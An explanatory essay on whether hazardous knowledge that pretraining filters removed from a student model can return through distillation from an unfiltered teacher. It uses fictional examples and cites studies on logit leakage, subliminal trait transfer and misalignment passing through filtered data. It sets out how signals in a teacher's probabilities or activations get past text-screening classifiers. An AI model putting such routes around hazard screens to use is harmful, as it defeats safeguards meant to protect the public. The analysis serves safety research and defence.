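# Hazardous knowledge in distillation: screening a teacher's text compared with training on its probabilities

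## What distillation passes from a teacher to a student

Knowledge distillation is a method of training one machine-learning model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Developers mostly use it to make a small, cheap model perform almost as well as a large one, and sometimes to merge several specialist models into one.

Distillation becomes a safety matter when a developer wants the student to lack something the teacher knows. A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. If the developer removes documents on a dangerous subject before pretraining, the model has little chance to learn that subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for material related to biological threats in *Deep Ignorance*. Their pipeline checks every document against a list of keywords and sends those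 with two or more matches to a classifier, a smaller model that scores how likely a document is to contain the unwanted material. The pipeline then removes documents that score above a set threshold. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document the keyword check flags. The resulting models held up well against further training meant to teach them the removed material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) treats filtering as the simplest way to shape a model's abilities during pretraining, and applies it to pieces of a document instead of the whole.

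If the developer trains this filtered student on the outputs of a teacher trained on unfiltered data, those outputs can reintroduce hazardous knowledge. Such knowledge would materially help someone cause mass harm, chiefly with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Some pipelines already combine filtering and distillation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtered pretraining followed by distillation, though with a safety teacher derived from the same filtered model. The obvious safeguard, text screening, runs a hazard classifier over the text and removes what it flags before the student trains, but it doesn't check the teacher's probabilities, which much distillation passes to the student.

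### Tokens, logits and hidden states

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it runs the tokens so far through a stack of layers. Every layer produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which is the model's internal representation of the text up to that point. As *OPRD* (2026) sets out, a final matrix turns the last hidden state into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

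$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. The probabilities sum to one and make up the model's distribution over the next token. The model writes by drawing a token from this distribution, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further, usually on a much smaller and more specific dataset.

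An invented example shows how a teacher's probabilities can contain information that its text omits. Someone asks a teacher for the gate code of a fictional Orrin House. The teacher has learned that the code starts with 4, but its developer has trained it to decline. So far it has written "The code is". For simplicity, suppose only three tokens can follow: "not" with a logit of 6, "4" with a logit of 3 and "7" with a logit of 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%. The teacher will most likely continue with "not something I can share", and a classifier would not flag the resulting sentence. However, "4" is still more than seven times as likely as "7", and raising the temperature to 3 increases the probability of "4" to 23.6%.

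The second digit is harder to recover. The teacher's probabilities depend on the preceding text, so that digit shows up clearly only where the text already includes a 4.

### Four forms of distillation

In sampled-text distillation, the student trains on text written by the teacher as it would on any other text. Kim and Rush (2016) developed this method for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. They ran the teacher over the source sentences of the training set, kept its highest-scoring translation of each, and trained a smaller network on the results. A student with two layers of 500 units roughly matched a teacher with four layers of 1,000. They found the translations with beam search, which keeps the few most promising partial sentences at each step and so approximates the teacher's most likely output. That one output accounted on average for only 1.3% of the teacher's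 probability between German and English, so the student saw very little of what the teacher might have written.

Many recent pipelines for reasoning models instead draw samples from the teacher at random. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* describes this as a Monte Carlo approximation, an estimate from random draws, to matching the teacher's whole distribution. Random sampling affects leakage because a procedure that always picks the most likely output would give "not" at Orrin House every time, whereas random draws would give "4" about once in twenty, putting the digit in the text where a classifier could catch it.

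Logit distillation trains the student on the probabilities themselves. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its usual form, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. At each position the student minimises

$$-\sum_{v} q(v \mid c)\,\log p(v \mid c)$$

where $c$ is the text so far, $v$ runs over the vocabulary, and $q$ and $p$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. With the teacher fixed, this is the same as minimising the forward KL divergence, a measure of the gap between the two distributions that weights each token by the teacher's probability. The text underneath can come from people or from a model.

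Hinton and his co-authors argued that much of what a teacher has learned is in the probabilities it gives to wrong answers. Their teacher might give one handwritten 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. The student can learn from these probabilities which digits each image resembles. Probabilities that small barely affect training, so while the student learns, both models apply a temperature that raises them.

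In their best-known experiment, Hinton and colleagues withheld every 3 from the images used to train a student, which learned only from the teacher's probabilities on images of the other nine digits. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because a single number, its bias term for "3", was too low. When the researchers raised that number, the student got 98.6% of the threes right, though they chose the size of the increase by looking at test performance. A 3 also shares strokes with 2s, 5s and 8s, all of which the student had seen. An isolated fact such as a gate code shares nothing with the facts around it, so the experiment is a poor guide to whether a student would learn such facts.

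A teacher's hidden states can serve as a target too. Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, picked a layer in the middle of the teacher and trained the student's own middle layer to predict it. Since the two layers usually differ in size, they added a small translating layer $r$ on the student's side and minimised

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert h_{\text{teacher}} - r(h_{\text{student}})\rVert^2$$

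before distilling the whole network on the teacher's outputs in the ordinary way. On a standard set of small photographs the student reached 91.6% accuracy against the teacher's 90.2%, with less than a third of the parameters.

That result was for image recognition. For language models, *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) reports that matching both hidden states and logits beat matching logits alone by 2–3%. But the students were made from a selection of the teacher's layers, so they began with much of its knowledge and with hidden states in the same format. A filtered student pretrained separately has neither advantage.

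In on-policy distillation, the student trains on text it wrote itself. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called generalized knowledge distillation, designed this way because a student that trains only on a fixed dataset gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. The student writes an answer, the teacher computes its next-token distribution at every position of that answer, and training moves the student's distribution towards the teacher's. A setting between 0 and 1 fixes the share of training text that comes from the student. At 0, with forward KL, the method is plain logit distillation. With a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 million to 800 million, the fully on-policy version improved on the starting student by 2.1 times as much as older methods did on summarization, and by 1.9 times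 as much on arithmetic problems.

On-policy methods vary in how much of the teacher's distribution the student gets. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses the reverse KL divergence, which weights differences between the two models by the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes training on the teacher's whole distribution, on its top few tokens, and on its probability for the one token the student wrote. If the teacher gives that one token a low probability, training discourages it without indicating a better choice. A token the student almost never writes gets little direct correction, even if the teacher strongly prefers it. A filtered student asked about a withheld subject would often have this problem, because it would rarely write the tokens the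 teacher prefers.

| Form | What the student receives | Who wrote the text | What a hazard classifier can read | Access needed to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | Text | The teacher | Everything the student trains on | Its written answers, as any chatbot service supplies them |
| Logits | Text, with the teacher's probabilities (all, or the top few) at each position | People, the teacher or another model | The text, but not the probabilities | Its logits or probabilities on chosen text; usually a shared vocabulary |
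| Hidden states | Text, with the teacher's activations at one or more layers | People, either model or another model | The text, but not the activations | Its weights, or software that exports its activations |
| On-policy | The teacher's probabilities on the student's own text | The student | The student's text, but not the teacher's grades | Its probabilities on fresh student text throughout training |

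Text screening still helps in the lower three rows, because dropping a passage also drops the probabilities and activations attached to it. This removes the positions where hazardous text is already on the page, which are also where the teacher's next-token probabilities would be most explicit. Hazardous information can still reach the student through the probabilities and activations at positions where the text looks innocent.

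### What could pass, what does pass, what a screen removes

Arguments about leakage tend to conflate how much information a signal could carry, how much of it a student actually learns, and how much a screen can remove. These amounts can differ widely.

Logits can carry far more information than sampled text, because they give a number for every token in the vocabulary at each position, while sampled text gives a single token. That capacity only sets an upper limit on what a student can learn. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million web passages and then distilled its logits into a 1.4-billion-parameter student on the same passages. They also trained a control model of the student's size on the passages without distillation. The teacher could continue 1,955 passages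 word for word that the control could not. The student could continue only 18 of these, even though it had trained on all 1,955 with the teacher's probabilities attached. Reciting fifty tokens exactly is much harder than knowing a fact, so I would not take 18 in 1,955 as the rate at which facts pass to a student, but the result does show that a student doesn't absorb everything in the teacher's probabilities.

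In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), students trained on a teacher's probabilities for some of the items it had memorized picked up non-trivial information about other items that the experimenters had held back. What a student learns also depends on its size and training budget. Song and Zheng cite scaling studies in which, past a certain point, a better teacher produced a worse student.

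What a student has learned is hard to measure. O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology documents to make them wrong, then trained models on the rewritten text. They expected this to reduce biothreat knowledge further, but test scores often rose in their filtered models. They suspect that the text made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the test questions. A higher score after distillation is therefore weak evidence that the student learned any particular fact from its teacher.

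Screening out the visible harm in a teacher's text may not change what the student learns. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports on training data in which a model carries out tasks step by step. Students became just as misaligned when the experimenters removed the harmful actions from the data as when they left them in. However, misalignment is a way of behaving, and knowledge may not transfer the same way.

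### Facts, skills and dispositions

A fact is a piece of information, such as the Orrin House code. A skill is the ability to handle new cases of a task, such as translating a sentence or finding a fault in a program. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way, such as refusing, flattering or bringing up owls. Hazardous knowledge consists of facts and skills, but much of the most striking evidence that things can pass from teacher to student despite a text screen is about dispositions.

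*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, describes a teacher model with a preference for owls that generated only sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to favour owls too, even after the experimenters had removed references to the trait. This is called subliminal learning. Nature Asia notes that the traits were simple and that the mechanism remains unclear. Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, while *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* cites work in which traits passed even between different model families.

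Even at its strongest, the owl result is weak evidence about whether distillation passes on facts. The student already had information about owls, and training only had to make it mention them more often. A filtered student's training data never included the gate code, so making it more likely to mention the code would not supply the digits. O'Brien and colleagues draw a similar distinction in trying to explain why filtering works against scientific knowledge but does poorly against toxic language. They hypothesize that precise knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, which a filter can remove, whereas a model can show a tendency without any precise knowledge.

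Skills are hard to screen out. Practice at fixing ordinary programs builds some of the ability needed to find weaknesses in other people's programs, but a classifier that looks for hazardous subjects would not flag it. Filtering also leaves many skills in place. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered biothreat questions well when given the relevant scientific abstract, so a few leaked facts could add a lot to what a student like that can do.

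## Theory: what a sampled token and a full distribution reveal

At any one position in a text, sampled-text distillation and logit distillation push the student in the same direction on average. The student can still learn different things from the two methods, because sampling is noisy, some ways of generating text leave out unlikely tokens, and a screen can remove text but not probabilities.

### The same push on average

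Take a single position and hold the preceding text fixed. As before, $q(v)$ and $p(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $v$. The forward KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

Training follows the gradient, which is the rate at which this loss changes as each of the student's logits changes. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, derive it in two steps. Write $s_v$ for the student's logit for token $v$. Raising $s_v$ raises $p(v)$ and lowers every other probability, at a rate that follows from the softmax formula:

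$$\frac{\partial p(i)}{\partial s_v}=p(i)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[i=v]-p(v)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[i=v]$ equals 1 when $i$ and $v$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. Putting this into the loss gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial s_v}=-\sum_i q(i)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[i=v]-p(v)\big)=p(v)-q(v)$$

because the teacher's probabilities sum to one. Training moves each logit against its gradient. A token's logit therefore rises when the teacher gives the token more probability than the student does, in proportion to the gap.

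In sampled-text distillation, the teacher draws one token $y$, and the student trains as if the teacher had given $y$ all of the probability. The target is a one-hot vector, with a 1 for $y$ and a 0 for everything else, so the gradient is $p(v)-\mathbf{1}[v=y]$. Over many draws, token $v$ comes up in a fraction $q(v)$ of them, and the average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\,p(v)-\mathbf{1}[v=y]\,\big]=p(v)-q(v)$$

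This is the gradient of logit distillation. Anshumann and colleagues proved the same for any sampling scheme whose average target equals the teacher's distribution. They also checked it on a 300-million-parameter student, randomly sampling from the teacher until they had about 12 distinct tokens at each position. The resulting gradient had the same length as the gradient from the full distribution and pointed within 4 degrees of it.

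Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, show that the student that best fits a set of samples gives each token a probability equal to its frequency among them. Those frequencies approach the teacher's probabilities as the samples accumulate. Given unlimited, unscreened samples at a temperature of 1, a student would therefore learn the same thing as it would from the teacher's logits on the same preceding text.

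The condition about preceding text matters in practice because a teacher that refuses requests about a subject will rarely generate the first half of a sentence that ends in the withheld fact. A human-written document can contain that first half, and logit distillation then passes on the teacher's probabilities for what comes next. The equality also applies only to the forward KL divergence, since the reverse KL divergence has a different gradient.

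### One harmless sentence

Suppose the Orvane process, a fictional way of fixing dye to cloth, depends on a made-up mineral called quenite, and its developer wants to withhold the mineral's name. We treat "quenite" as one token for now. After the words "The Orvane process uses", the teacher assigns a probability of 0.5 to "steam", 0.2 to "quenite" and 0.15 to "salt". It splits the remaining 0.15 among thousands of other tokens, none above 0.001. A filtered student that has never seen the word "quenite" gives it a probability of one in a million.

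The teacher then writes "The Orvane process uses steam to fix the dye." This sentence contains nothing a classifier should flag. The table shows how much training at the position after "uses" changes each of the student's logits, before multiplying by the learning rate.

| Token | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push from the sampled word "steam" | Push from the teacher's full distribution |
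|---|---|---|---|---|
| steam | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| quenite | 0.2 | 0.000001 | −0.000001 | +0.2 |
| salt | 0.15 | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.05 |

Training on the sampled sentence raises the student's logit for "steam" as the next word and slightly lowers its logit for "quenite". Training on the teacher's probabilities at the same position raises "quenite" as much as "steam", although "quenite" appears nowhere in the text.

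If the teacher had written many such sentences, one in five would have contained "quenite". Each of those would have raised the student's logit for the word by almost 1, which gives the same average of 0.2. But the word would also have appeared in the text given to the classifier.

### Rare tokens and noise

A sampled token adds either 0 or 1 to the target for $v$, with a variance of $q(v)(1-q(v))$. For "quenite" the standard deviation is 0.4, twice the teacher's probability of 0.2, so the average gets close to the true value only after a few dozen samples.

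Unlikely tokens need far more. Suppose the teacher also gives 0.0001 to "tarrow", an invented substitute for quenite. The chance that it appears at least once in 10,000 samples of this one context is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.63$$

Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 samples, and estimating the probability to within about 10% takes around a million. The teacher's logits give the exact probability after one pass over the text.

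But the student may not learn much from it. Training on logits pushes "tarrow" up by only about 0.0001 each time, whereas training on sampled text pushes it up by almost 1 about once in 10,000 draws, so the average push is again the same. With a realistic number of samples, most students trained on text would never see "tarrow" in this context. Every student trained on logits would get a push, but one too small to matter much by itself.

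Zhao and Zhu derive how quickly the best possible student's error shrinks in the worst case, given a finite number of contexts $S$, a vocabulary of size $V$ and $n$ training examples. They measure error by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the teacher's and student's probabilities. The error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{SV/n}$ when the student trains on sampled tokens, and to $S/n$ when it trains on full distributions. Vocabulary size does not affect the second rate because a single example gives the probability of every token in its context, so the remaining error comes from contexts the student has not yet seen.

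Ignoring constants, for a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens and a target error of 0.1, these formulas imply that learning from sampled tokens requires 2.6 million times as many examples as learning from full distributions. This worst case spreads the teacher's probability over the whole vocabulary, and the analysis assumes that a student learns nothing about one context from another. No real pipeline would face a gap that large, because language models usually concentrate probability on a few tokens and generalise across contexts.

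*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its models, describes on-policy distillation from more than ten specialist teachers. Earlier methods often estimated the gap between teacher and student from the one token the student had sampled. DeepSeek's developers found that this gave noisy gradients and often made training unstable, so they used the teachers' full distributions.

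### Screening changes the target

Text screening breaks the equality between samples and logits, and drawing more samples can't restore it. The student now trains on the teacher's distribution conditional on passing the screen. Let $a(v)$ be the chance that a passage passes if its next token is $v$. Among the passages that remain, token $v$ has the probability

$$q_{\text{kept}}(v)=\frac{q(v)\,a(v)}{\sum_u q(u)\,a(u)}$$

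Suppose the classifier removes 95% of the passages that continue with "quenite" and no others. The student's target for "quenite" falls from 0.2 to $0.01/0.81$, or about 1.2%. If the classifier removed every such passage, the target would be zero, and training on each remaining sentence about the Orvane process would slightly lower the student's probability for the word.

With logit distillation, the same classifier removes the same passages and leaves the other 81%. In each remaining passage, the teacher's probability for "quenite" after "uses" is still 0.2. Screening reduces how often the student trains on that distribution but does not change the distribution itself.

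The words after "quenite" are harder to recover, like the second digit of the Orrin House code. If the removed passages continued "quenite soaked in brine for nine days", the teacher would give high probability to "soaked", "brine" and "nine" only after "quenite", and the classifier has removed nearly all of those positions. The retained text therefore exposes the first token of the removed continuation and very little of the rest.

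A tokenizer would probably split an unfamiliar word into fragments, perhaps "qu", "en" and "ite". The teacher's probabilities after "uses" would then reveal only "qu". But the student might also train on the harmless sentence "The Orvane process uses quartz sand". If the tokenizer splits "quartz" after "qu", the teacher's probabilities at that point would also favour "en". A short name can therefore leak through a few ordinary sentences. A long procedure is safer, because each step leaks only where some retained text leads up to it.

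*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) used this gap deliberately, trying to pass a teacher's preference for an animal to the student only through next-token distributions. The experimenters filtered references to the animal out of the prompts, and out of the student's own continuations at every training step. The filters flagged 0.29% of the students' continuations, against 0.09% for control students whose teacher had no such preference. The flagged share grew during training for the students but not for the controls, which is consistent with the students picking up the preference despite the filter. However, the experiment tested the transfer of a preference rather than of an unfamiliar fact.

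### How much one position can carry

Entropy measures the average information in a random draw. For a token drawn from a vocabulary of 262,144, it reaches its maximum of $\log_2 262{,}144 = 18$ bits only when every token is equally likely. At most positions it is far lower. At Orrin House, where the teacher gave "not" a probability of 94.7%, a sampled token carries about a third of a bit on average.

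The numbers in a full set of logits can't vary independently, because the teacher computes all of them from the $d$ numbers in its last hidden state, where $d$ is the width of the model:

$$z = Ug + b$$

Here $g$ is the hidden state, $U$ is a fixed matrix with one row of $d$ numbers for each token, and $b$ is a fixed offset that many models leave out. For models without the offset, *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) states that a matrix of logits from any number of contexts has rank at most $d$, where rank is the number of independent directions in which the rows vary. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) proves that turning logits into log-probabilities can add one more dimension, because it subtracts the same number from every logit in a context.

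The limit applies to the full distribution and hardly restricts the teacher's ability to produce any particular token. Godey and Artzi prove that a width of 2 is enough to give the most likely token the right probability, however large the vocabulary.

In a toy teacher of width 2, the bottleneck makes the tokens' probabilities depend on one another. Let the hidden state be $(g_1, g_2)$, and let the logits be 0 for "steam", $g_1$ for "salt", $g_2$ for "clay" and $g_1+g_2$ for "quenite". If the teacher makes "salt" half as likely as "steam" and "clay" a third as likely, then "quenite" must be a sixth as likely as "steam". Anyone who knows the matrix $U$ can work this out without seeing the probability of "quenite".

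Real models work the same way on a larger scale. Each difference between two log-probabilities gives one equation about the hidden state, so $d+1$ log-probabilities give enough equations to solve for all $d$ numbers, provided the equations are independent. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested this on seven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*. They could reconstruct each teacher's entire distribution almost perfectly from $d+1$ or more tokens. For Qwen3-8B, where $d$ is 4,096, the error vanished at 4,097 tokens.

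For anyone who has the teacher's output matrix, full logits are therefore nearly equivalent to the last hidden state. DeepSeek's pipeline relies on this, storing only the teachers' last hidden states and rebuilding the logits during training. The equivalence doesn't extend to hidden states from earlier layers, which may contain information that the last layer discards.

For Qwen3-8B, Khanbayov and Kurban put the full logits at 303,872 bytes per position and the last hidden state, from which the logits are computed, at 8,192 bytes, or 65,536 bits. A sampled token from the same model carries at most about 17 bits. Measured by the size of the hidden state, the logits have several thousand times the capacity of a sampled token.

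The bottleneck also makes it hard to withhold a token by deleting it from the logits. With many more tokens than dimensions, the rows of the output matrix must overlap, so training that raises one token's logit tends to raise its neighbours' logits too. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers a preference for a named commercial entity and left that name out of the distillation loss. The students' probability for the name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its starting value. In one model, removing the overlap between the name's row and neighbouring rows stopped the effect, while a random edit of the same size did not. Like the animal experiment, this one tested the transfer of a preference rather than knowledge.

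A student learns much less than these upper bounds allow. Most of the 65,536 bits describe ordinary features of the next word, such as its grammar and topic. There is no reason to expect the hidden state after "The Orvane process uses" to contain the Orrin House gate code.

The student's output layer is also a bottleneck. The gradient starts with one number per vocabulary token and must pass back through this layer to reach the rest of the network. Godey and Artzi found that the output layer removed 95–99% of the gradient's size in five model families. They also trained a model on a trivial artificial language in which each sequence repeats one symbol. With 131,072 symbols, the model failed to learn the language properly at any learning rate they tried, even though a network of that width can represent the solution. They studied ordinary training on text, so the share removed in distillation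 could be different, but the student's output layer compresses that gradient too.

### Temperature

Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling:

$$q^{(T)}(v)=\frac{q(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u q(u)^{1/T}}$$

Raising the temperature $T$ above 1 keeps the tokens in the same order of probability but shrinks the ratios between their probabilities. In the Orvane example, "steam" is 5,000 times as likely as "tarrow" at a temperature of 1, but only 17 times as likely at a temperature of 3.

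Temperatures below 1 do the opposite, which matters when the teacher writes text. At 0.5, every probability is squared before rescaling. The chance of "quenite" drops from 20% to about 13%, and the chance of "tarrow" from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 31 million. A teacher that always picks its most likely token would write neither. Token frequencies in text generated either way don't match the teacher's original distribution, so a student would learn less about unlikely tokens from even unlimited samples than from logits at a temperature of 1.

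Some services return the probability of each token they write, but not of the alternatives. Zhao and Zhu show that these probabilities can help a student learn faster. The obvious method is to weight each sampled token's loss by the teacher's probability for it, but this teaches the student the squared distribution, as if the teacher had written at a temperature of 0.5. Zhao and Zhu give a different loss that avoids this.

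When both models use a temperature of $T$ in logit distillation, Hinton and colleagues show that the gradient becomes

$$\frac{1}{T}\big(p^{(T)}(v)-q^{(T)}(v)\big)\;\approx\;\frac{s_v-t_v}{N\,T^2}$$

where $t_v$ is the teacher's logit and $N$ is the number of tokens. The approximation holds when $T$ is large compared with the logits and each model's logits average zero. In that limit, the student matches the teacher's logits directly, and an unlikely token counts as much as a likely one. The gradient also shrinks as $1/T^2$, so developers who combine this loss with ordinary training on text multiply it by $T^2$.

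Suppose the filtered student gives "quenite" and "tarrow" a probability of one in a million each. At a temperature of 1, the push on "quenite" is about 2,000 times the push on "tarrow". In the high-temperature limit, the ratio falls below three, assuming the two models' logits otherwise agree on average. The developer gets this effect without changing the text, whereas a teacher writing at such a temperature would produce gibberish.

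High temperatures also amplify noise. Hinton and colleagues point out that ordinary training barely constrains very low logits, so some of them may be meaningless. In experiments with memorized data, leakage was greater at higher temperatures.

### Top-k truncation

Anshumann and colleagues estimate that storing the full distribution at every position for a trillion tokens of text would take 128 petabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary. Many developers therefore keep only the teacher's $k$ most probable tokens, with $k$ often between 10 and about 100. A related method, top-p truncation, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that both methods approach the full distribution as more tokens are kept.

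What happens to the discarded tokens depends on the loss. In the simplest version, the developer drops them from the teacher's side only. Let $K$ be the set of retained tokens and $m=\sum_{u\in K}q(u)$ their total probability. Anshumann and colleagues derive the gradient

$$m\,p(v)-q(v)$$

for retained tokens. For discarded ones it is $m\,p(v)$, which is always positive, so training pushes them towards zero. The retained tokens end up with $q(v)/m$, more than the teacher gave them. If a developer kept only the top two tokens in the Orvane example, "quenite" would rise from 0.2 to about 0.29, while the student would learn to avoid "tarrow".

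In another common version, the developer rescales both models' probabilities over the retained tokens before comparing them. Khanbayov and Kurban show that this loss depends only on the ratios among those tokens. The logits of discarded tokens receive no direct gradient, so their total probability can drift. In an example with 12 tokens and $k=4$, the student's probability outside the top four rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while the loss stays at zero.

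A third option adds a category for all tokens outside the top $k$. The student then learns how much total probability the teacher gives those tokens, but not how it is divided among them.

Truncating a distribution to its top $k$ tokens introduces a systematic error that random sampling avoids. The top $k$ tokens approximate any single distribution as closely as $k$ tokens can, but they omit the same unlikely tokens every time, whereas the errors of random samples cancel out. On the 300-million-parameter student, the gradient from the top 12 tokens was 58 degrees away from the full distribution's gradient, and the gradient from the top 300 was still 30 degrees away.

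Khanbayov and Kurban warn that passing on the tail more faithfully does harm if it contains harmful content. But dropping unlikely tokens does not reliably prevent leakage, because truncation removes tokens by their rank at one position, whatever their meaning. "Quenite" ranks second after "The Orvane process uses", so any $k$ above 1 keeps it. "Tarrow" falls outside the top 100 there, but it might rank first after "When their usual mineral runs out, Orvane dyers switch to", an opening that a hazard classifier could easily let through.

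## Experiments with random labels and invented facts

It is hard to measure how much a student learns from its teacher by testing real hazardous knowledge. If a filtered student answers a chemistry question correctly after distillation, it may have learned the answer from the teacher, but it may also have worked it out from ordinary chemistry, seen it in a document the filter missed, or guessed it from the wording of the question. Experimenters therefore often use knowledge that the student could not have found elsewhere, such as randomly assigned labels or facts about invented people.

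Suppose an experimenter invents 1,000 houses like Orrin House and gives each a random four-digit gate code. The experimenter trains a teacher on all the codes, then distils it into a student using text about 800 of the houses. If the student gives the right codes for the other 200 much more often than one time in 10,000, the information must have come through the teacher's outputs.

The teacher has to have learned the codes, and training on them doesn't guarantee that. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023), models pretrained on one biography per invented person later answered only 9.7% of questions about those people correctly. Models pretrained on five differently worded versions of each biography, with the sentences shuffled, answered over 96.6% correctly. Any form of distillation would look safe if the teacher had learned the codes as poorly as the models given one biography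 per person.

The student must also start without the knowledge, which needs checking when the invented facts are realistic. *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (2024) describes discarding invented biographies whose subjects shared a name with a Wikipedia entry.

Distillation can raise a student's score by teaching it the format or style of the answers, so a control student should learn from a clean teacher, one trained in the same way but without the codes. Some test items should also be absent from the distillation data, because only those items test what would get past a perfect text screen. If the text gives a house's code, the student can learn it from the text, and a classifier could have removed it.

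### Solving for the teacher's weights

Freya Behrens and Lenka Zdeborová ran a series of such tests in *Dataset distillation for memorized data*. In each, a teacher memorized $n$ items. The student trained on a fraction $\rho$ of them, using the teacher's probabilities as targets, and was then tested on the rest. Most of the experiments used random labels, so a student trained only on the correct labels of its own items could do no better than chance on the others.

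The simplest demonstration used points on a plane, each with one of three random labels. The training set contained 60% of the points. Students trained on labels alone got about 30% of the remaining points right, and those trained on the teacher's probabilities got about 50%. With 20 possible labels and a larger network, the figures were 6% and 66%.

Logistic regression, a model with no hidden layers, allows an exact explanation. Each item is a list $x$ of $d$ random numbers with one of two labels. The teacher has $d$ weights $w$ and computes a single logit,

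$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d,$$

whose sign gives the label. A theorem by Thomas Cover implies that for large $d$ such a teacher can memorize about $2d$ randomly labelled items. Behrens and Zdeborová measured a limit of $1.96d$ at $d = 1{,}600$.

Each logit the student trains on gives one equation in the teacher's $d$ unknown weights. The student trains on $\rho n$ logits, so it can recover all the weights once $\rho n$ reaches $d$, or equivalently, once $n/d$ reaches $1/\rho$.

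When $d = 1{,}000$ and $n = 1{,}600$, $n/d$ is 1.6, so the teacher can memorize every item. A student shown 80% of the items receives 1,280 logits, and 1,000 of them are enough to determine the 1,000 weights. It can then use those weights to compute the teacher's logit, and so the label, for each of the 320 items it never saw. If it had received only the 1,280 labels, it would get about 160 of the 320 right, because the labels are independent coin flips.

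The experiments matched this prediction. With 80% of items shown, the predicted threshold was an $n/d$ of 1.25, and held-out accuracy reached 99% at about 1.26. Below the threshold, the student could still do better than chance, and its accuracy exceeded 55% when $n$ and $\rho$ were large enough. The teacher had fitted its weights to all the items, so each of its logits depended slightly on the labels of items the student never saw.

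Adding more classes widened the range in which full recovery was possible. The number of items the teacher can memorize grows roughly in proportion to $c/\log c$ for $c$ classes, while the number needed to recover the teacher stays roughly constant because each item supplies one logit per class.

### Copying a teacher's memory

In a network with hidden layers, the student can't simply solve a set of linear equations. It has to find a match by training.

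Behrens and Zdeborová tested this with modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Such a network first memorizes its training pairs and only much later learns the rule, a delay known as grokking. They stopped the training at three points to get one teacher that had mostly memorized, one that had begun to generalize and one that had fully learned the rule.

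At a temperature of 10, students of the memorizing teacher did better on held-out pairs that the teacher had memorized than on pairs it had never seen. Once they had trained on enough of the teacher's pairs, they got all the held-out memorized ones right. But they did not learn to add, and on pairs new to the teacher they did no better than the teacher, despite training for five times as long.

At a temperature of 0.1, the teacher's probabilities were close to one-hot, and the choice of teacher no longer mattered. With enough pairs, students learned the rule on their own.

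The third set of experiments again used random labels, with 100 classes and networks that had one hidden layer of 500 ReLU units, a standard type of artificial neuron. When the teacher had memorized 25,000 items, the student's accuracy on held-out items rose steadily with the share of items it saw. When the teacher had memorized 100,000, the student could not fit even its training items perfectly until that share passed a certain level. Its accuracy on both training and held-out items then jumped to 100%.

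Behrens and Zdeborová think the student can reach two solutions. It can memorize the probabilities for each training item, which leaks some information about the others, or it can match the teacher's whole function, which leaks everything. They compared an ordinary student with students trained on shuffled targets, where each item received the teacher's probabilities for a different item of the same class. The right class still had the highest probability, but the targets had no other link to the item. Just before the jump, the ordinary student's training accuracy was close to that of the students trained on shuffled targets, which fits the idea that it was still memorizing.

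### Which probabilities matter

The size of the leak depended heavily on temperature throughout. The leak disappears as the temperature approaches zero, and very high temperatures also erase the information about the labels. Most of the striking results came from temperatures of 10 or 20, so they don't show how much would leak in a pipeline that uses a temperature of 1.

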